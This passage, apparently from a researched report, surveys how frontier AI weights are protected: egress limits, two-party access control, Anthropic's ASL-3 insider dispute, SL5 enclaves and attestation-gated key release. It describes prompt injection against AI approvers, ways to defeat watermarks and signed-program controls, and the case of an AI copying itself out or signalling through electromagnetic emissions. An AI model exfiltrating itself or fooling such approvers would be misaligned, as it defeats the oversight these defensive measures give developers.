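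RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, with 44 attack vectors and five levels of its own. Techniques are much harder to contain than weights because someone can give one away in a short conversation, while a company can keep its weights in a few places.

### A card, a cipher key and a weights file

Centralising the copies makes theft harder. The older custody schemes also had ways to recover after a theft, but most of these do not work for weights.

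| Question | Payment card | Navy cipher key | Weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the owner notice a theft? | Usually, because the card is missing or odd payments appear | Not if a spy photographs it | Only if monitoring catches the data leaving |
| Can the owner count the copies? | Yes, because the chip resists copying | Printed copies only | Only those on its own systems |
| Does it expire? | Yes, on a set date | Yes, at the next key change, but it still opens recorded messages | No, though newer models reduce its value |
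| Can the owner revoke it? | Yes, by blocking the account | Yes, by having everyone change keys | No |
| Can the owner issue a replacement? | Yes, with a new key | Yes, to everyone on the circuit | Only by training another model, and the old one still runs |
| Can each holder have a different one? | Yes | Not if they share a circuit | Only by adding marks that don't affect use |
| Can anyone prove its destruction? | Yes | The printed page, with two witnesses | One disk, perhaps, but not every copy |

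Cipher keys fall in between, as the Walker case shows. An inventory could not detect that Walker had photographed the keys, just as it cannot detect that a weights file has been copied. But the Navy could make his photographs useless for future messages by changing the keys.

That remedy and revoking a signing key both work because the bank or the fleet can stop accepting or using a stolen key, which ends its future value. A thief can run a stolen model without anyone's acceptance, so the company has nothing comparable to withdraw.

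The owner may also never know about a theft, as SecurityWeek notes. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became well known because the leakers posted the files publicly. A thief who wanted a model for private use would have no reason to do that, so the known leaks may be a poor guide to how many thefts there have been.

It is difficult to prove that model weights have been destroyed, even when everyone is honest. If a customer's contract ends, its staff can erase a disk in front of witnesses, as Navy personnel do with expired keys. The witnesses can confirm that the disk is empty, but they cannot check whether anyone made another copy.

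### Changing the key after the weights have gone

A company that discovers a theft will probably change its encryption keys, and it should. But what that achieves depends on what the thief took. In the two-terabyte example, the stored file changes like this:

- before: Encrypt(data key 1, weights)
- after: Encrypt(data key 2, weights)

Replacing data key 1 with data key 2 does not change the weights. A thief who copied them unencrypted from a server's memory needs neither key, so even daily key changes would not make the stolen copy less useful.

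Changing the key helps if the thief has only the encrypted file, for example from a stolen backup. The company can re-encrypt its own copies under data key 2 and destroy every copy of data key 1, which makes the stolen backup unreadable. Once the thief has both the file and its key, or the unencrypted weights, the company can no longer make the stolen copy unreadable.

Training a new model would be the nearest equivalent to posting a customer a new card, but it would not disable the old model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

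### Every working copy is a master copy

A bank can issue millions of cards because a stolen card key exposes one account, not the issuer master key. If 1,000 cardholders each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a card this year, the bank can expect to replace about one.

Weights have no such lesser version. Anyone who copies them from a server in even the smallest data centre can make further copies, fine-tune them (train them a little more) for a new purpose, or remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. If a company keeps its weights in 1,000 places, each with an independent 0.1% risk of theft, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 63%.

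A company can restore some difference in value between its tiers by limiting where it sends its best model. It might run the frontier model in two strongly protected data centres and put a smaller, weaker one in the rest. A theft from one of the others would then do less damage, but customers would get slower or worse answers.

### What holds a thief back

Stealing weights is not the same as benefiting from them, and a thief has some practical problems to solve.

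A company has time to notice terabytes leaving, but RAND advises companies not to rely on the full size of the weights when they set limits on outgoing data. A copy with fewer bits per weight can still perform well, as Miqu did. Many large models also contain several "experts", blocks of weights, and use only some of them on any given piece of text. RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND suggests assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file.

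Running a two-terabyte model takes at least 15 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, such as NVIDIA's H200, because the model has to fit in their combined memory. A four-bit copy of 500 gigabytes takes four. A hobbyist is unlikely to own these chips, but cloud companies rent them by the hour. RAND put the computing cost of running a frontier model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. A thousand tokens make about 750 words, so a million words would cost less than $7. (RAND's figure of $0.0065 per word should be per thousand words.) The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, though RAND thinks it may be possible to infer that from the structure of the weights.

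Stolen models lose value as better ones appear, and few people have a use for a stolen model when a better one is free to download. LLaMA lost much of its importance within five months, when Meta gave away its successor. The timing depends on competitors, and the owner can't speed it up. The loss of value also varies by use. A stolen model that writes mediocre marketing copy is soon worthless, but one that can help somebody make a weapon remains dangerous for as long as the weapon works.

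Needing to rent large clusters would not stop a state, which may also want the model mainly to study how its rival built it. These practical limits are therefore most useful against the attackers whom ordinary security already has the best chance of stopping. Some attackers may not need the weights at all, since they can train their own model to imitate the original's answers.

### Marking each copy

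A company can try to tell copies of a model apart even if they all work equally well. Mensch described the leaked Mistral model as watermarked, meaning that it carried a hidden mark, but his announcement did not explain what part the mark played in tracing the leak to a customer.

In a simple version of the idea, a company sends a model to eight partners, numbered 0 to 7 so three bits can identify each one. It secretly picks 3,000 weights, 1,000 for each bit, and nudges them slightly up for a 1 or down for a 0. Partner 5 (101 in binary) gets a copy with the first thousand nudged up, the second thousand down and the third thousand up. If a copy leaks, the company compares those 3,000 weights with the original and takes a majority vote on each bit to recover the partner's number. The other trillion or so weights are unchanged, and the model works as before.

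A thief can defeat this mark by quantising the file, since rounding every weight to one of 16 values wipes out very small nudges. Partners 5 and 6 (101 and 110) could also compare their files, find the 2,000 differences and scramble them. The first thousand nudged weights are the same in both copies, so the partners wouldn't find those, and the company could still narrow the leak down to partners 4 to 7.

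A mark in the model's behaviour would be sturdier. The company could train each copy to give a particular odd answer to a secret question, then test a suspicious online service without seeing its weights. Further training by the thief might erase that answer. The company would also have to train each copy separately, and sign each one separately because marking a file changes its digest.

Marking each customer's copy of the weights, like numbering code books, helps trace a leak but does not prevent copying. The mark can identify the customer that leaked a copy, though usually not the employee, and only after the leak becomes public. That may well deter a partner who values the relationship or an employee who fears prosecution, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service that intends to keep the file to itself.

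### Models that need a missing piece

A more ambitious idea is to make the copied file useless by itself. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the AdaLoc scheme, which relies on a small share of a network's weights having most of the influence on its results. The owner records the positions and values of some of these weights as the "key", then sets those weights to zero in the file. An authorised user writes the values back.

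Earlier locking schemes tended to fail when the owner trained the model further, because the changes undid the lock. AdaLoc confines later training to the key weights, so the rest of the file never changes. Wang and colleagues tested it on six fairly small image and language models. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories, a locked model was right 1.02% of the time, about the same as guessing. In the same setting, the older schemes still gave someone without the key 76–93% accuracy.

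The scheme assumes that trusted hardware stores the key safely, and it does not cover attacks on that hardware. Its main weakness as protection for a frontier model is that a server needs the key weights to answer a question. If the server writes them back into the model, the complete model is in its memory again, and the scheme protects no more than ordinary encryption would. It would add protection if the key weights could stay inside a protected part of the chip that did its share of the calculation there, since the rest of the model could then be in ordinary memory. A thief might also try to train replacements for the missing weights. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who does this with limited data, but a rival state with its own training data and thousands of chips would be much harder to defend against.

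*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes Tiered Language Models, which restrict access to some abilities with a secret rearrangement of the weights instead of leaving some values out. Anyone can download the weights and run an ordinary model. The key lists pairs of components in different layers, covering about 5% of the weights. Swapping each pair gives the model extra abilities.

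The developer has to plan for this from the start, because shuffling the weights of a finished model ruins it. During the main training, the software updates the model in its ordinary arrangement at every step and in the secret arrangement at, for example, every twentieth, which adds about 5% to the computation. Afterwards the developer trains only the movable weights on the private material, in the secret arrangement, while penalising any change in the public model's behaviour.

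El Feghali and colleagues trained models of 180 million and 650 million parameters. In one experiment they taught the smaller model 400 invented biographies. With the key it recalled every one, and without the key it recalled none. They then attacked it in two ways:

- An attacker who knew half the biographies trained the public model on them, hoping to bring out the rest. After 100 passes through the data, it still could not produce any of the other half.
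- An attacker who knew part of the key applied only those swaps. The model stayed close to useless until the attacker had more than 90% of the key.

An older approach, in which developers train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, does worse on the first test. El Feghali and colleagues cite work in which a small number of examples was enough to restore the ability without the password.

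The result on partial keys is an observation about one small model and does not establish a threshold scheme. Unlike a holder of too few of Shamir's shares, somebody with 85% of the swaps could keep guessing the others, and El Feghali and colleagues do not prove how hard that would be. An organisation that wants several officers to control such a key should split it with a threshold scheme instead of giving each officer some of the swaps.

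The private training leaves traces, and a simple test of weight magnitudes could partly identify which weights the key moves, though not where they go. The experiments used abilities such as Spanish and recall of made-up facts in place of dangerous ones that models of this size do not have. Frontier models are more than a thousand times larger and may behave differently.

Even if the lock holds, the company has to guard the key instead of the weights. El Feghali and colleagues calculate that the key for a model of 100 billion parameters could be as small as 266 kilobytes. That fits in fewer than 200 network packets, so its theft, like that of an encryption key, would be hard to detect in network traffic. Every authorised user would have the same key. Replacing a leaked key would mean training a new model, and everybody who had downloaded the old model could still unlock it with the leaked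 key.

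## Access tiers inside AI companies and their cloud providers, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which are for models that might significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that the model was that capable, but it could no longer rule it out. Some of the protections restrict what the model will tell users. The rest guard the weights, since anyone who stole them could run the model without those restrictions.

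Anthropic said its security measures for the weights came to more than 100 controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main ones, of which two-party control is closest to the older custody rules. When an employee needs access to the weights:

1. She proves who she is with a physical security key, a small device that makes a stolen password useless on its own.
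2. She gives a reason.
3. A second person approves the request when she makes it.
4. The system opens access for a limited time and then closes it automatically.
5. Security records go to a central log, where software looks for anything unusual.

In 2023 Anthropic proposed that a second person approve each access request, and by 2025 it had automated the process. Each approval covers one request, so a manager can't approve a colleague's access for the whole year. Anthropic did not publish how long a grant lasts or who may act as the second person. Both details matter because two friends on the same team could approve each other's requests indefinitely.

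Anthropic uses allowlisting to block unapproved programs on employees' devices. Programmers must cryptographically sign their changes to the code that protects the weights, and some changes need extra reviewers. The company also places decoys on its network that employees have no legitimate reason to access.

In May 2025, Anthropic still listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as a next step, so some must have remained. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 10% on whether it had set quantitative security targets for each level of risk. The closest it had to such a target was an estimate that 5–10% of employees would need to work on security. The actual share was 5.2%, but a staffing figure doesn't measure how hard the weights are to steal.

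### Slowing the file down

Anthropic considered its egress limits, the caps on outgoing data, the most experimental of the new controls, and called them preliminary. The time a thief needs depends on the speed of the connection and the size of the copy. The table covers the 2-terabyte example file, its 500-gigabyte four-bit copy, and a 200-gigabyte copy, in line with RAND's advice to assume that a useful file could be ten times smaller:

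| Outgoing speed | 2 terabytes | 500 gigabytes | 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 6 days | 2 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days | 58 days | 23 days |

At the lower speeds, a security team has days or months to notice the theft and cut the connection. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to finish unnoticed, even after breaking through most of its other defences. Setting limits also required the company to learn what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect intruders.

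Bandwidth limits do not protect the 32-byte data key. At 100 kilobytes per second, the key transfers in about a third of a millisecond, and any limit that allows a one-line answer will also allow the key.

The limit also has to allow for customer traffic. If a data centre sends out a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, its legitimate traffic is 4 megabytes per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have the 2-terabyte file in less than six days. A busier service needs a higher limit, which makes theft faster. The company can lower the limit by sending less. If three-quarters of the tokens are reasoning that the model writes before its final answer, removing them before the text leaves the protected area cuts the traffic to 1 megabyte per second.

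A thief who got into ten data centres, each capped at 100 kilobytes per second, could copy a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 23 days instead of 231. A company therefore has to monitor the total across all the sites it uses, including those owned by other companies.

### Who counts as an insider

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their customers, and the machines that run it hold its weights. In its 2025 report, Anthropic requires such partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including access approvals, audit logs and protection against insiders. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that this requirement was not enough to meet Anthropic's published policy.

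The policy promised strong protection against several kinds of attacker, including "corporate espionage teams". All three cloud companies have commercial reasons to want a leading competitor's model. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of them approved a theft, its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. He concluded that Anthropic was breaking its promise unless it could protect the weights from the cloud companies hosting them.

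Jason Clinton, one of Anthropic's security chiefs, replied that the company applied the ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, without exception. Habryka asked whether that meant a cloud company could not extract the weights even with its executives' support. Clinton then pointed briefly to a policy change. According to Anthropic, the company amended a footnote on 14 May 2025 to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers covered by ASL-3. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

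The amended footnote defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, took this to include people at cloud companies, and cited a US government definition of insider threats that he thought supported this reading. Habryka thought an insider was someone who worked for Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, compared with 50 to 100 on his own.

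Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that authorisation did not matter, because the footnote refers to access to the machines, which a data-centre executive can more or less walk up to. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people authorised to use the weights and did not know why the footnote was worded differently.

Habryka has the better case on the wording. The policy attaches the footnote to the words "internal employees", which is an odd place to define the staff of another company. Karnofsky's argument about risk is stronger. He was mainly worried about individuals or small groups of terrorists getting hold of a model this capable, and a theft by Microsoft would hardly make that more likely.

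They also disagreed about whether a cloud company would ever try. Habryka put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile in the following year at about 6%. He imagined a time when 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and stealing Anthropic's weights would raise its chance of having it by 10 percentage points. The expected gain would be 3% of the company's value (30% × 10%). With a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft would be profitable only if discovery cost less than 30% of that value. One critic, Max Hodak, objected that executives would face prison and the company would suffer permanent damage. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain.

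Under the footnote, anyone who can make a request in the two-party system counts as a sophisticated insider, because they can request temporary access to the weights. Anthropic's strictest access rule therefore makes theft harder for employees whom its security commitment excludes. The company committed only to stopping people without such access, including outsiders who had stolen an employee's account.

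Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording and had come to doubt whether such a detailed policy was a good idea. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026, describing it as a voluntary framework and promising more transparency about its decisions. The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, covers recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with rules for outside reviewers. The safety levels, including ASL-3, have moved to an appendix of notes.

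The payment-card industry avoids this kind of argument by requiring every key custodian to be an employee of the card bureau itself.

### A checklist for Security Level 3

ASL-3 is different from RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), which is meant to withstand insiders as well as crime syndicates. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), published two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, stated that no company met SL3.

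RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 controls for reaching that level. RAND chose them to counter 31 attack methods that it considers highly feasible, and says a company could adopt them gradually over six to 12 months. Even over 12 months, a company would have to add about five controls a week, and some of them will change how researchers work every day.

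RAND adapted the controls from a catalogue that NIST publishes for US government systems. The catalogue includes entries on dual authorisation, on separating duties so that nobody checks their own work, and on managing keys. Many entries leave details for the organisation to fill in. The one on dual authorisation requires two approvals for certain privileged commands but lets the organisation choose the commands. An AI company that listed only the deletion of backups could truthfully report that it had dual authorisation, even though a single engineer could still copy the weights.

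### Enclaves for the weights

A more demanding standard addresses some of these gaps. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch the protections on within six months of deciding to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of the standard as *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They thank OpenAI's head of security and several Anthropic staff for contributing, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

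In the draft, a company puts its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the internet. Inside that network are weight enclaves, smaller isolated areas that contain every system with direct access to the weights. The main rules for an enclave are:

- It sits in a single building or site, and no network cable joins it to another enclave.
- It runs only software that the company has tested and signed. Nobody may write and run code there interactively.
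- Hardware caps the speed of outgoing data, so the cap holds even if an intruder controls the software.
- Any larger transfer travels on encrypted drives.

The last rule would mean using couriers again. A 2-terabyte file fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the company would need to number the drives, collect signatures for them and have witnesses when they are destroyed, much as the Navy did with its key lists. Losing an encrypted drive is harmless as long as the key travels separately.

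Thiergart and colleagues want the cap on outgoing data to prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt, but they have not settled on a figure. RAND's top class of attacker may spend several years on one operation. To keep a 200-gigabyte copy from leaving within three years, the cap would have to be about 2 kilobytes, or roughly 500 tokens, per second. That might suit a small research group reading a model's conclusions, but it is useless for a public service. The draft therefore focuses on companies that use their best models internally to automate AI research. It says that if a model's necessary output is not much smaller than its weights, the company needs some other protection.

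Even if every program must be signed, an intruder could steal the weights by running approved programs in sequence. One program might copy part of the weights into a shared area of memory, and another might send whatever it finds there to a different machine. Each could pass its own review. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip enforce an approved order of operations, or combining the operations into a few large programs that reviewers can check as a whole. They say both ideas need more work.

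RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses the separate problem of serving customers from a site this secure. It proposes purpose-built data centres that only run finished models and are divided into strictly separated parts, with links that can physically carry data in only one direction. Customers' questions still have to come in and answers have to go out, so the outgoing link would need its own cap.

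### Five grades of trust

The SL5 draft also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary employees to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the person and their references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

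Obligations increase with each grade. People at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 they must also give notice of travel, and at SenL-5 they also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two must be present. A visiting engineer from a chip supplier needs an escort even if his employer trusts him. Anthropic would have avoided most of the dispute over insiders if it had graded people by what they can access, regardless of employer.

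Any operation on the weights needs two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. Companies can enforce this with split knowledge or with software that waits for both approvals. NIST's catalogue suggests rotating these duties to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation works well when both people approve with their own credentials, but badly when each remembers part of a secret, because a custodian who changes roles could learn more than one part. Card bureaus therefore never let a custodian move from one component to another.

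The rule also requires many staff. Keeping two custodians on duty at one site around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or nine people on 40-hour weeks before allowing for holidays. Five such sites would need 45 custodians, more than twice the 20 people who would be allowed to copy weights under RAND's 2024 version of SL3. A company can avoid this by letting the machines run unattended and opening the secure area only at set times, if it can accept slower repairs.

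Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a determined foreign state. In a June 2026 revision, the SL5 Task Force described two ways to vet staff with access to the enclaves. A company could formally partner with a government, which can use its own investigators. This would give the strongest assurance but might require a new law. Alternatively, a company could run the five-level system itself.

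### Who holds what

These ideas give the following tiers for the 2-terabyte model. The approval rules reasonably combine the practices described so far, but no standard prescribes them in this form.

| Tier | What it holds | Who approves | What a compromise yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central: offline safe | Top private key and root signing key | Officers from separate departments, meeting in person | The power to unwrap every site's key-encrypting key and to approve false release keys |
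| Central: release system | Release signing key and the list of approved sites | One team proposes and another approves | A malicious program that every server accepts, including those holding the weights |
| Regional: each site's key service | Key-encrypting key, inside a hardware security module | Two people to admit a new server type; software for routine requests | The data key, and so the whole model if the thief has an encrypted copy |
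| Operational: servers | Data key and unencrypted weights | Two people, one a weight custodian, for each staff session | The whole model, as fast as the egress limit allows |
| Operational: research interface | Results of approved calculations | The project's leader, within fixed limits | Those results, and the weights only if the interface leaks them |

A customer's account would come below all of these, since it holds nothing except the answers to the customer's questions.

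The servers in the operational tier can lose as much as the central safe, but they are harder to guard because they answer requests constantly, while a company can open the safe four times a year in front of witnesses. Most of the company's security spending should therefore go to the operational tier, even though older schemes protect the master key most heavily.

At the regional tier, a thief needs both a key and the encrypted file. If the same administrators run the key service and the backups, bribing one of them could be enough to get both. The company should give the two jobs to different people who report to different managers.

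### When the requester or the approver is an AI

Two-party control assumes that both parties are people, but AI systems now do some of the work on both sides. Anthropic's 2025 report describes using Claude to help review routine code changes, mostly in less sensitive files, so that the extra checks would not slow its engineers. Thiergart and colleagues expect a company near the top level to have its models design and run research experiments. Their draft places those experiments outside the weight enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges.

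AI agents can make more access requests than people can review. If 500 agents each make four requests a day, and a person spends three minutes on each, the reviews take 100 hours a day, which is more than 12 people's full working day. A company that can't spare that many reviewers will be tempted to approve requests in bulk, which makes the second person's approval a formality. It would do better to give agents narrow standing permissions that never include reading or copying the weights, and to keep individual approval for the few requests that go beyond those permissions.

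An agent also can't touch a security key to prove its identity, so it uses a credential stored on the machine where it runs. Anyone who controls that machine can make requests in the agent's name. Short-lived credentials don't prevent this while the intruder stays on the machine.

AI approvers read every request in full and don't get tired or feel awkward about refusing a friend, but two copies of one model are not independent. Suppose each approver misses 5% of malicious requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.25% of them. If the second approver is a copy of the first and repeats four-fifths of its mistakes, both miss 4%, which is barely better than a single check.

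When a model judges access requests, an attacker can try wording the reason for a request as an instruction to the model, or hiding an instruction in an attached file. Thiergart and colleagues warn about material designed to fool AI systems that review code, and they regard detecting it reliably as an unsolved research problem. A human approver can also be deceived, but an attacker can test a request thousands of times on a copy of a widely available model before sending it.

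The draft treats an AI that might sabotage research or copy itself out as a new kind of insider, though it leaves specific countermeasures to later versions. It calls for shielded racks partly because an advanced model could send hidden messages through a computer's electromagnetic emissions. A model that approves requests to copy its own weights would have a conflict of interest.

It is probably safest to let an AI refuse requests but not grant them. It could screen every request and block the suspicious ones, while two people still approve any operation on the weights. This keeps most of the benefit of a reviewer that doesn't tire, and a manipulated model could cause delays but could not release the weights. Companies will feel pressure to relax this rule as agents take over more of the work, because human approval will be the slowest step.

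### What the rules cost researchers

In a weight enclave, each version of a program needs testing and a signature before it runs, which slows the quick trial and error that much AI research involves. A researcher studying a model's internal workings might try ten versions of a script in an afternoon. If each approval takes half a day, ten versions take a full working week.

Training one model across several sites is affected even more, because the data centres have to keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the weights. At 1 megabyte per second, a single 2-terabyte update would take 23 days. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be impossible under their rules. One idea, which they call speculative, is to carry the updates between sites on drives once a day.

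Nationality may also affect researchers' access. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, wherever they were, from its two newest models. *Amazon CEO flagged Anthropic AI risks to Washington*, a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, says Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone. Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at a University of California institute, complained that the order barred even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from research and development. The order concerned use of the models, not custody of the weights, but it shows how disruptive a clearance system could be for companies that recruit worldwide. The SL5 draft does not yet settle how to screen people who are not US citizens.

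Anthropic reported that its code-review rules had not significantly slowed its engineers. That is believable for a system that leaves people free to experiment once they have access, but it is weak evidence about how much enclaves would slow them.

### Whether anyone will reach the top

Some people who follow AI security think no company will ever reach SL5. They believe such strict isolation would slow a company so much that less careful rivals would overtake it, and the best-protected model would no longer be the one most worth stealing. Others doubt that any measures could keep out a major state for two years if the theft were one of its top priorities.

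The SL5 Task Force, which promotes the standard, describes current best practice as short of SL5 in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It thinks that, without a change of course, AI will probably be automating AI research before any company reaches SL5. Some requirements also depend on chip makers. The enclaves need chips that block access from their host machine and resist physical tampering, and chip makers have to design those features years in advance.

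The argument about rivals is weaker if every leading company has to meet the same standard, or if a company isolates only its strongest model and does most of its work on others. Isolating only the strongest model still leaves the company exposed whenever it wants to sell that model to the public.

Anthropic gave up some time for security in late 2026. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the company had postponed its next model and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. But six weeks is shorter than the six to 12 months that RAND allows for SL3, and the facilities and chips for SL5 would take years.

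## Releasing decryption keys only to verified hardware, 2023 to 2026

An administrator of an ordinary server can read anything in its memory, including the weights of a model it is running. Cloud staff have this access to the machines they rent out, and so does an intruder who steals an administrator's password. Confidential computing is meant to remove this access. The processor encrypts one program's memory and stops everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from reading it. An AI company can then send the data key only to servers that prove they are running in this mode, with software the company has approved.

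### Memory the administrator can't read

Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others. The processor encrypts data before writing it to the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back, using a key that it creates at start-up and doesn't reveal.

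Most of a model's arithmetic happens on AI chips, so the weights need protection there too. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode for this with its H100 chip. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a usable system has to cover the whole path. The customer's question must arrive encrypted, the weights must stay protected while the chip holds them, and the answer must leave encrypted for the person who asked.

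Naskar (2026), in *TESSERA*, tested a small computer without such protection. Its processor and AI chip shared one memory, as in many robots and phones. With ordinary administrator rights and without exploiting a software flaw, Naskar recovered every weight of three small models exactly.

The leading AI companies have taken up the idea. Gekker and colleagues note that OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI chips, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. Anthropic has published a joint paper on running models this way with the security company Irregular, then named Pattern Labs. Microsoft and OpenAI are building such systems on Microsoft's cloud, as are Amazon and Anthropic on Amazon's. More than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the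 ways to improve AI security. (Three of the 12 people who wrote *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, which earns its living by assessing AI companies' security.)

### How a server earns the data key

The processor's memory key disappears when the machine restarts, and large services start and stop machines all day. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that each new machine therefore has to get the data key from somewhere else. Kubernetes, a common program for managing groups of servers, already hands out secrets according to the identity each program presents. But the administrators the key must be protected from usually run Kubernetes too, so its identity checks don't protect against them. A key broker instead requires evidence from the chip before it releases the key.

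Suppose the encrypted 2-terabyte file is already on a server's disks. The server gets the key as follows:

1. The server starts its protected area. The chip computes a digest of the software loaded there, called the measurement.
2. The protected software asks the broker for a challenge, and the broker sends a random number that it will accept only once.
3. The software creates a new key pair, the transport key. The chip signs the measurement, the challenge and the public half of the transport key with an identity key that never leaves the chip. An AI chip supplies evidence of its own if the policy calls for it.
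4. The broker checks that the certificates lead back to the chip maker, that the signature is valid, that nobody has revoked the chip's certificate, and that the challenge is the one it just sent. It then looks for the measurement on its approved list.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the data key to the transport key and sends it.
6. The software opens the data key inside protected memory and uses it to decrypt the weights.

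The two messages that matter are:

- evidence = Sign(chip's identity key, measurement ‖ challenge ‖ transport public key)
- sealed key = Encrypt(transport public key, data key)

The challenge prevents an attacker from replaying evidence that the server sent earlier, when its software was still genuine. The transport key protects against an attacker who passes the challenge to a genuine server and forwards its evidence as his own. The broker would accept the evidence, but only the genuine server could decrypt the reply.

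The measurement shows which software is running, but the AI company has to judge whether that software is safe. If the approved program includes a command that exports the weights for debugging, a verified server will run that command too. Every security update changes the measurement. The company has to approve the new version before installing it, or its own servers will not receive the key. It then has to withdraw approval of the old version, or an attacker can start a server with the flaw the update fixed and still pass verification.

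An administrator who can add a measurement to the approved list can get the data key by approving a program that prints it. Changes to the list therefore need the same two approvals as copying the weights. If a power cut restarts 500 servers while the broker is down, none of them can load the model, which is why Fortanix (2026), a security company that sells key release, runs its service on several machines at once. Its survey found that 93% of AI leaders knew that ordinary encryption does not protect data during processing, but only half could fully verify that protection was in place while a model ran. These figures are only a rough indication, because Fortanix sells such protection.

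### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

The same method can protect a model on a machine that the AI company doesn't control. A bank may want to run a frontier model in its own building because its records can't leave, while the AI company fears that the bank, or somebody who works there, will copy the weights. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released a developer preview of the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open format for this situation. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said "WCM protects the model from the customer" in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

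A manifest identifies the weights and sets the policy for releasing their key. According to Siddique's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation), the policy lists the approved measurements of the serving software and the kinds of hardware evidence the broker requires. The builder, which made the model, and the custodian, which runs the broker, both sign the manifest. The manifest can also point to a signature in the OpenSSF format, so that a customer can check who published the weights before asking to unlock them.

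The broker must already know which manifest is genuine and accept no other. If it checked only that the signatures were valid, a dishonest customer could write a lenient policy and sign it with two keys of its own, and the broker would accept it.

The choice of custodian probably matters more than anything in the format. If the bank acts as its own custodian, its administrators run both the server that requests the key and the broker that controls its release, so they could take the key from the broker. An AI company would want to run the broker itself, have a third party run it, or share the job under a scheme that divides each release among several organisations.

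Siddique ran the public example to show how a change in software affects the broker's decision. The broker released the key to a server with an approved measurement. It refused a second request, identical except for the measurement of a modified program, reporting that the measurement was not on the accepted list. The example runs as one ordinary program on one computer, with made-up evidence, a placeholder key and no model weights, so it tests only the broker's decision.

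OPAQUE also published 91 test cases for software that implements the format, in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover the signatures on manifests, the decision to release a key, the rules for a server that already has a key, and the ancestry of models that customers derive from others. The company's own software passed all of them, but the cases use invented certificates in place of the chip makers' real ones and leave out the cryptographic check of evidence from AI chips. Leaving out that check is a serious omission for large models, because their weights are on those chips most of the time.

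OPAQUE says it has run the real exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. It also says two separate builds of its software were identical across 5,948 files, which lets outsiders confirm that the program matches the published code. None of this is independent certification. The specification has not reached version 1.0, and Siddique accepts in an Agentic AI Foundation article that an open format needs implementations by other people. An AI company could reasonably use it in trials now, but relying on it to send a frontier model to a customer would be rash.

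### Withdrawing access

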